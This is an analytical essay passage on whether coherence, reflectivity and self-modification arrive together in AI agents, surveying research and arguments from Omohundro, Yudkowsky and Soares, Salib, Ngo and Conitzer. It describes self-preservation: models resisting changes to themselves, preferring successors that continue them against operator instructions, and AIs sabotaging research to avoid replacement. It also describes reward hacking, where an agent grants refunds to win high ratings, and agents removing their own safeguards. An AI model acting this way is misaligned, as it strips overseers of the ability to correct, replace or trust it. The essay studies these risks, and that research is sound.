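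Safety declined in different patterns across experiments. When Shao and colleagues trained models on problems the models had written, safety fell gradually over 200 steps. A customer-service agent with a memory seemed stable for 50 rounds and then changed abruptly. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a third pattern in simulated household tasks. The success rate of harmful requests rose early on, then levelled off, and did not return to its original level for any model. Safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

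These curves show that an assessor can't test an agent's safety once and assume that the agent will stay as it was. The customer-service agent would have passed a test at round 50. The curves don't test Tětek and colleagues' bound, which concerns the worst case for a total utility that nobody has measured here.

Theorem 16 doesn't apply to these systems because, unlike the realistic agent, they don't predict how a new memory or workflow will change their later behaviour and judge that behaviour by their original goals. They keep what seemed to help with the task and, like the ignorant agent, overlook how a change will affect their later choices. So their decline isn't evidence that an agent with foresight would let its goals change.

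Losing a tendency to refuse isn't quite the same as losing a goal, either. The coding agent was still trying to write working code. Whether we say its goals changed depends on whether avoiding harm was one of its goals or only a habit from training.

*SEABench* (2026) compares agents that had modified themselves with copies that hadn't, which makes it easier to tell what self-modification contributed. In 3,435 attempts each, the modified agents had 1,105 safety failures (32.2%) and the unmodified ones had 833 (24.3%). Only the modified agent failed in 514 test cases, and only the unmodified one failed in 242. So self-modification made failures more common overall but seems to have prevented some. The test cases came from a procedure designed to put the agents under stress, so failure rates in ordinary use may be quite different.

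*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that nobody has yet established how often agents drift when no attacker is involved. To find out, researchers would need to give agents harmless material to learn from and repeat the same safety tests throughout. They would also need to record both the changes the agents kept and those they rejected. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a decline in safety came from the way an agent selects its changes or from something simpler, such as a longer prompt.

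### Agents that can edit their own values

In most of these experiments, safety declined as a side effect of changes made for other reasons. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) is a more direct test because its agents could edit their own values. Researchers gave coding agents different values, such as openness or conservation, and had them improve their programs over many rounds. When the values were fixed, agents told to value openness got the best results on one benchmark, and those told to value conservation got the worst. When the agents could revise their values in every round, the differences in performance shrank to about a third. The openness agents did worse than before, and the conservation agents did better.

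If the agents had kept the values they were given, we would expect the differences to remain, so the result suggests that they didn't treat those values as goals to protect. This evidence is indirect, since the comparison is between scores and not values. When Stroganov let models rewrite their own system prompts, the values stayed much the same, but those models had chosen the values themselves, which may explain the different result. Models may keep values that their training already favours and drop ones that somebody has written into a prompt. Nobody has yet tested this by giving the same model both kinds of value and letting it edit them.

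Asking a model whether it wants to keep its goals is a poor substitute for such experiments. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on descriptions of what they are. Some of them then rejected changes to themselves, and approved of copying themselves, more often than the original models did, even when the descriptions mentioned no goals or preferences. A model can therefore say it wants to stay the same because of a self-description it was trained on, without calculating which future would best serve a goal. The models only answered hypothetical questions, so they might have acted differently with real access to their own files.

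A better test is to offer a copy of the agent some edits to itself and see which ones it makes. One edit could raise the score the agent records for itself without improving its work, which a hedonistic agent would accept. Another could remove a safeguard that the agent doesn't need for today's task but will need tomorrow. An ignorant agent would have no reason to refuse this edit, and might make it in some trials and not in others. If the agent reliably declines both, the developers should also try correcting one of its goals, because a realistic agent is likely to resist that as well.

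## Judging whether the three properties arrive together

A realistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, has all three properties. It maximizes the expected value of one utility function, foresees how changes to itself will affect its later choices, and can make those changes. Current systems fall well short of this, but several writers expect capable agents to eventually have all three. If they are right, a developer who finds one property in an agent should prepare for the other two.

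### From a goal to a rational self-improver

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made the best-known argument of this kind. He described tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, and called them *drives* because a system will act on them unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he started from a system that is simply trying to achieve some goal. For a robot that wants to win at chess, the steps are roughly these:

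1. The robot could change its own software or hardware. A better search algorithm would help it in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve itself.
2. A bad change would hurt it in every later game, so it studies its own design closely before changing anything.
3. Later versions of the robot will also modify themselves. To make sure that they serve its present goals, it writes those goals down clearly as a utility function.
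4. Inconsistent preferences waste resources and let others exploit the robot, so it removes them.
5. A version with a different utility function would win fewer games, so the robot protects the function it has.

The wish to self-modify therefore leads to reflectivity, then to coherence and goal preservation. Competitors and natural selection also put pressure on a system to fix its inconsistencies, but only those that somebody is currently exploiting, whereas a system that examines itself can look for all of them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro calls rational systems "a kind of attracting surface", meaning that self-improving systems keep moving towards rationality.

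The robot will want to improve itself only if it looks far ahead, treats its own code as something its actions can affect, and has a goal that greater ability would serve. To study its own design, it must already be able to predict what a change would do to it, so it must be somewhat reflective from the start. It can write its goals down as a utility function only if one function can express them. If it has a gap in its preferences, like the one between the egg and the album, it would have to invent a preference to fill it.

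Omohundro says the robot would remove its inconsistencies because any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is open to exploitation. Thornley found no theorem showing that all such agents are exploitable. Omohundro also limits the claim to repairs that don't take too many resources, and a complicated system might have many inconsistencies that would take more resources to fix than to tolerate. The conclusion that the robot would protect its utility function follows only if it judges the future by its present one, which the hedonistic agent does not do.

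Omohundro allows a few exceptions to this last step. An agent might delete part of its utility function to save memory if it never expects to need that part. Its utility function might reward it for changing that function. Or it might give itself a desire for revenge, and let others know, to deter attackers. He regards these cases as odd, but the last may be fairly common among agents that others can threaten.

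### Reflection on conflicting drives

*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) starts from a messier agent, which training has left with several conflicting drives. As the agent becomes more capable, it notices the conflicts and resolves them, and it has to use its present preferences to decide what to keep. For example, an agent might be curious because curiosity helped it learn. Once it can calculate how much a piece of information is worth, it may replace its curiosity with the calculation, unless it also values being curious.

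An agent that keeps changing itself in this way is likely to reach a *reflective equilibrium*, where its core preferences no longer change much. These preferences can be very strange. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall will see that wanting them leads to more of them, so it has no reason to stop wanting them. It would still fix its overconfident predictions, because those get in the way of almost any goal.

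In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that today's AIs can't remake themselves like this because they don't understand their own weights. They expect later systems to be able to, perhaps by building a successor that is easier to understand. The argument also assumes that the agent has preferences that can settle its conflicts, and that the process ends.

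The second of these assumptions is doubtful given how Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe people. Someone who drives to the same shop a hundred times may come to value the drive for its own sake and miss it after moving away. An agent that keeps acquiring new values this way may never settle. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the result to depend on small accidents early in the process, so it is hard to predict which preferences survive even if some equilibrium is likely.

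An agent can be in equilibrium without being coherent in the strict sense. If it can't compare the egg with the album but follows Thornley's rule, its incomplete preferences don't make it lose anything it cares about. It then has no reason, given its present preferences, to complete them, so it could be stable as it is.

### A powerful AI that doesn't improve itself

Yudkowsky has also described a powerful AI that lacks extensive self-modification. *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, defines a "KANSI" agent as one that runs on algorithms people understand and doesn't modify itself extensively. Its power might come from a very large computing cluster. Its builders would monitor the problems it was working on and would have much less reason to worry about which of its traits would survive self-modification.

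Nobody knows whether such an agent could compete with one that improves itself. Builders who set out to make one also can't be sure they will succeed. People can't rewire their brains to do arithmetic better, so they invented calculators. An agent that would prefer to think differently might likewise build something in its surroundings to do that thinking. Omohundro expects the same of an agent whose designers deny it access to its code or train it to dislike editing that code. It could build other agents, or add a new layer of software on top of its existing code and edit only that layer.

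A commenter on the Arbital entry doubted that self-modification is a separate problem, seeing no meaningful difference between an AI modifying itself and AI systems helping to design AI. The commenter argued that if developers can control this year's systems, using them to help design next year's doesn't make next year's much harder to control. The reply was that AI may be far more useful for design than for control. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, for example, improved itself to some extent, but Lenat had to handle every problem of control himself.

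The commenter's point fits current practice better than the picture of an agent editing its own source code. A company whose models write most of its code could ban each model from modifying itself and still lose track of how the next one works. The ban would help with problems that depend on an agent's access to itself, such as an agent removing its own safeguards.

### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

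Reflectivity could even prevent self-modification. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a more capable AI threatens its predecessor for the same reasons that it threatens people. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal, which is how it makes them. If it trained an improved version with the same reward, that version might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting instead. From the first AI's point of view, the successor would waste metal on the wrong activity and might destroy anything that got in its way.

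Copying the reward function doesn't solve this, because the first AI learned its actual goal in training, and nobody knows how to find that goal among billions of weights. Exact copies may not help either. If the AI wants to maximize the metal that *it* bends, each copy will want the same for itself and compete with the original.

According to Salib, whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on which of three abilities it gains first: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, or making a successor share its goals. He thinks recognizing the risk is the easiest, since most people can follow the argument, and making a successor share its goals is the hardest. He therefore predicts that AI progress will pause at roughly human-level ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

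We can work out how cautious such an AI should be. Let $V_0$ be the value it expects if it stays as it is, $V_+$ the value if it builds a successor that shares its goals, and $V_-$ the value if it builds one that doesn't. If $p$ is the probability that the successor shares its goals, building it is worthwhile when

$$p\,V_+ + (1-p)\,V_- > V_0$$

With values of 10, 100 and 0, the AI should build the successor if $p$ is above 10%. An AI that can already achieve 9 out of a possible 10 should wait until $p$ is above 90%. So the argument works best for agents with modest goals. An agent with an enormous goal and little power might build the successor even when $p$ is low.

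The AI's choice also depends on what it expects people to do. Salib points out that developers tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive, and suggests that AIs might sabotage human research to prevent this. But an AI that expects to be replaced also has less to lose by building a successor. If staying as it is were worth 1 instead of 10, the AI in the first example should build the successor whenever $p$ is above 1%.

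An agent could also improve itself in ways that carry little risk to its goals, such as buying faster processors, writing better tools, or making copies that shut down after finishing one task. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively safe, although he thinks a large increase in speed could change an agent's priorities. An agent might become much more powerful through such steps before it had to risk retraining itself.

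Caution would also have to be nearly universal. If 99 AIs out of 100 refuse to build a successor, the one that doesn't see the danger may build it anyway. Salib hopes that AIs could coordinate better than people, for instance by showing each other their code, but they would have to understand what they were shown. He also warns that people might build a narrow tool that improves AI but has no awareness of goals, though he doesn't count such a tool as self-improving.

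Current models can explain these risks, yet they still help to build AI. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, asked a model to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The model did so without further instructions, and when he asked it to improve the small model, it tried and evaluated various changes, with some success. This is a weak test of Salib's argument, because the small model didn't threaten anything the larger one might want. The use of Claude to build its successors is a better test. Either the models don't have goals that they care about passing on, or they don't apply the argument to themselves.

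### Agency in separate parts

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, divides goal-directed agency into six traits, each of which comes in degrees:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
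- Scale: it takes distant and long-term effects into account.
- Coherence: its parts work together to carry out the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

Coherence in Ngo's sense is more about unity of action than about the axioms, since a system could rank everything consistently and still have parts that obstruct each other. Self-awareness, another trait on his list, is only the beginning of reflectivity. But the list makes it easier to picture a highly intelligent system that lacks one or more of these traits. For example, a model trained on abstract descriptions of physics might represent the world in great detail without representing itself. A satellite navigator takes outcomes into account when it avoids traffic but has hardly any of the other traits.

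Ngo thinks these traits appear only if training selects for them. He can imagine a language model that has none of these traits but answers questions no human can answer. He also gives the opposing argument that people developed general intelligence by pursuing goals in an open-ended environment, and AI may need similar training. How much agency AI systems have would then depend on how developers train them, rather than on intelligence alone.

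Developers could also supply the parts of agency separately. One component might hold a written goal, a second describe the situation, a third propose plans and a fourth carry them out. Similarly, a patient can use a doctor's plan without the doctor deciding what the patient wants. An assessor would then have to test both the whole system and its components. A fixed program that ranks the proposed plans could make the system's choices consistent even if the language model that writes the plans has circular preferences. But the planning component might also have acquired other goals in training and propose plans that favour them.

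### Six links between the properties

Three properties give six possible links of the form "an agent with this property will also have that one".

| Link | Best argument | Counterexample | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence to reflectivity | An agent plans better if it can predict itself | A chess program that looks one move ahead | Incentive, for agents that already plan |
| Coherence to self-modification | Greater ability helps with almost any goal | The same program, which can't edit its code | Incentive, limited by the access developers give |
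| Reflectivity to coherence | An agent that notices its inconsistencies can remove them | A frozen model that accurately predicts its own inconsistent choices | Incentive, for agents that can change their preferences |
| Reflectivity to self-modification | An agent can see how it would think better | An agent that fears its successor's goals | Incentive, which can point either way |
| Self-modification to coherence | Inconsistencies waste resources, so an agent edits them out | A program that changes random characters in its code | Incentive, or whatever developers select for |
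| Self-modification to reflectivity | Careless changes are dangerous, so an agent studies itself first | The same random program | Incentive, or a design choice that makes the search faster |

None of these links is logically necessary, because each has at least one counterexample. A narrower link comes close to being necessary. To choose an edit *because* it serves its goals, an agent must represent those goals in some way. Deliberate self-improvement therefore requires a little reflectivity, even though self-modification in general doesn't.

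Current models provide little evidence that coherence leads to reflectivity. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences, but Blandfort and Pawar detected no improvement in self-prediction when they compared newer models with smaller ones. The two groups tested different models, so their results are only roughly comparable. The incentive to develop reflectivity may also be weak for a language model, because developers choose its training tasks and few of them require it to predict its own later behaviour.

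Perfect coherence can give an agent less reason to change how it decides. Under Demski and colleagues' assumptions, an agent that follows UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Agents would mostly self-modify to become faster or more capable, and whether they want that depends on their goals. An AI that wants to be as unintelligent as possible, an example from LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, would have no reason to improve, though it might well edit itself to become less intelligent. In practice, SEAL and the Darwin Gödel Machine modify themselves because researchers built a procedure for it.

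The evidence that reflectivity leads to coherence is slightly better. GPT-4 wrote that it would remove the cycles in its card preferences, and reasoning made most of Ajayi and colleagues' models more consistent. But reasoning about two options is different from examining one's own preferences. As Grace's conditions imply, an agent that can't alter its preferences may notice an inconsistency but be unable to remove it. To test the link directly, researchers could show a model its inconsistent choices, let it save notes about them, and measure its consistency on new questions.

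How an agent thinks of itself may matter more for self-modification than how well it knows itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, the original models handed control of a successor to the human operator in 96% of responses and made the successor a continuation of themselves in 4%. Researchers then trained versions to identify with their model family, their goals or their preferences, all of which a successor could share. These versions made the successor their continuation in 43% to 48% of responses, against the operator's instruction. There is no sign that the training made their self-knowledge more accurate. The models were only answering questions about what they would do, but their answers are a reason to ask what an agent counts as itself before predicting how it will treat a successor.

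Self-modification leads to coherence only if something in the process favours consistent choices. An agent that judges its own edits might favour consistent choices because inconsistent ones leave it worse off. Selection by benchmark score favours them only as far as they raise the score. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a procedure that revises itself may also adopt different preferences or relax its standards for accepting changes, so any guarantee about the old procedure needs checking again. Researchers could test whether selection by score makes agents more consistent by running the same preference test on a parent and its descendants in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

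Current systems support a weak version of the link from self-modification to reflectivity, since the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine read their own code and logs to decide what to change. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives an example of self-modification that may need no self-knowledge. Google used AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, to improve the training of the language models that AlphaEvolve is based on. A search like this works the same way whether or not the system knows that the models are its own.

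### Whether they stay apart

These counterexamples prove that the properties can exist apart, but they may not stay apart once developers train agents on harder tasks and agents compete with each other. The chess program remains simple because nobody is trying to make it do harder tasks, such as running a company.

The clearest pressure is towards coherence. *Agency and Coherence* describes a hypothetical population of simple replicators, each with random reflexes for changing its surroundings. Some turn A into B, B into C and C back into A, so they end up where they started. Others never go in circles, so they reach useful situations more often and leave more descendants. Once these consistent replicators are common, they can exploit the inconsistent ones, which increases the pressure. A model that trains alone faces only the weaker pressure to waste less effort.

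Consistency may also slow an agent down. A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* compares an agent that never takes an inconsistent step with one that does so 1% of the time but takes 1% less time per step. The faster agent has a $0.99^{68} \approx 50.5\%$ chance of completing 68 steps without an inconsistency, so it usually wins on tasks up to that length and loses on longer ones. If this is roughly right, we should expect agents to become more coherent as developers give them longer tasks, but to keep the inconsistencies that rarely hurt their performance. Language models already do a great deal of work well while failing Ajayi and colleagues' ladders.

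Ngo expects economic pressure to favour agency in general, because an agent that can work out how to achieve a goal is useful for more tasks. The same pressure would also bring some reflectivity, because an agent that works for weeks has to know which tasks it can do reliably and which it should hand over to someone else. But this self-knowledge could be very narrow. A coding agent might learn to predict how often its programs will fail without learning anything about what it would do with more power.

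Ngo also notes that being more agentic helps an agent achieve its goals, so an agent that can modify itself has a reason to become more agentic. This would strengthen the other pressures, but only after the agent had access to the relevant parts of itself. Developers can therefore keep self-modification separate more easily than the other two properties, provided they want to and the agent doesn't find a way around them.

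Whether they will want to depends partly on their competitors. Conitzer models two parties that each decide whether to start a process of recursive self-improvement. Starting it brings a benefit of 1 to whoever does so, and each process causes an expected damage of $r$ to both. One party's payoffs are then:

| | The other starts | The other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1-2r$ | $1-r$ |
| Don't start | $-r$ | $0$ |

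If $r$ is below 1, each party does better by starting, whatever the other does. But if $r$ is above 1/2, both would be better off if neither started. When $r$ is between 1/2 and 1, the game is therefore a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both. If $r$ is above 1, even a purely self-interested party has no reason to start.

The result changes if a second process adds no further damage, for instance because any such process would end in the same catastrophe. Then each party gets $1-r$ when both start. If the other party has already started, starting is always better, because the damage will happen anyway. If the other party hasn't started, starting is better only if $r$ is below 1. If $r$ is above 1, there are two stable outcomes, one where both start and one where neither does.

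Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other might as well enjoy some too, but it would be odd for either to light the first one. He suggests they could start out of habit, if they had always lit small candles and now only large ones were available. He thinks AI companies may be in a similar position and should be able to coordinate on not starting.

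His examples give both parties the same estimate of $r$, and coordination becomes harder if they disagree. Suppose two companies starting would do no more damage than one, and one company puts $r$ at 0.5. It will start whatever its competitor does. A competitor that puts $r$ at 1.5 will still prefer to start too, because it expects $-0.5$ if it does and $-1.5$ if it doesn't. One optimistic company is then enough to make both start, unless someone can change its estimate or stop it.
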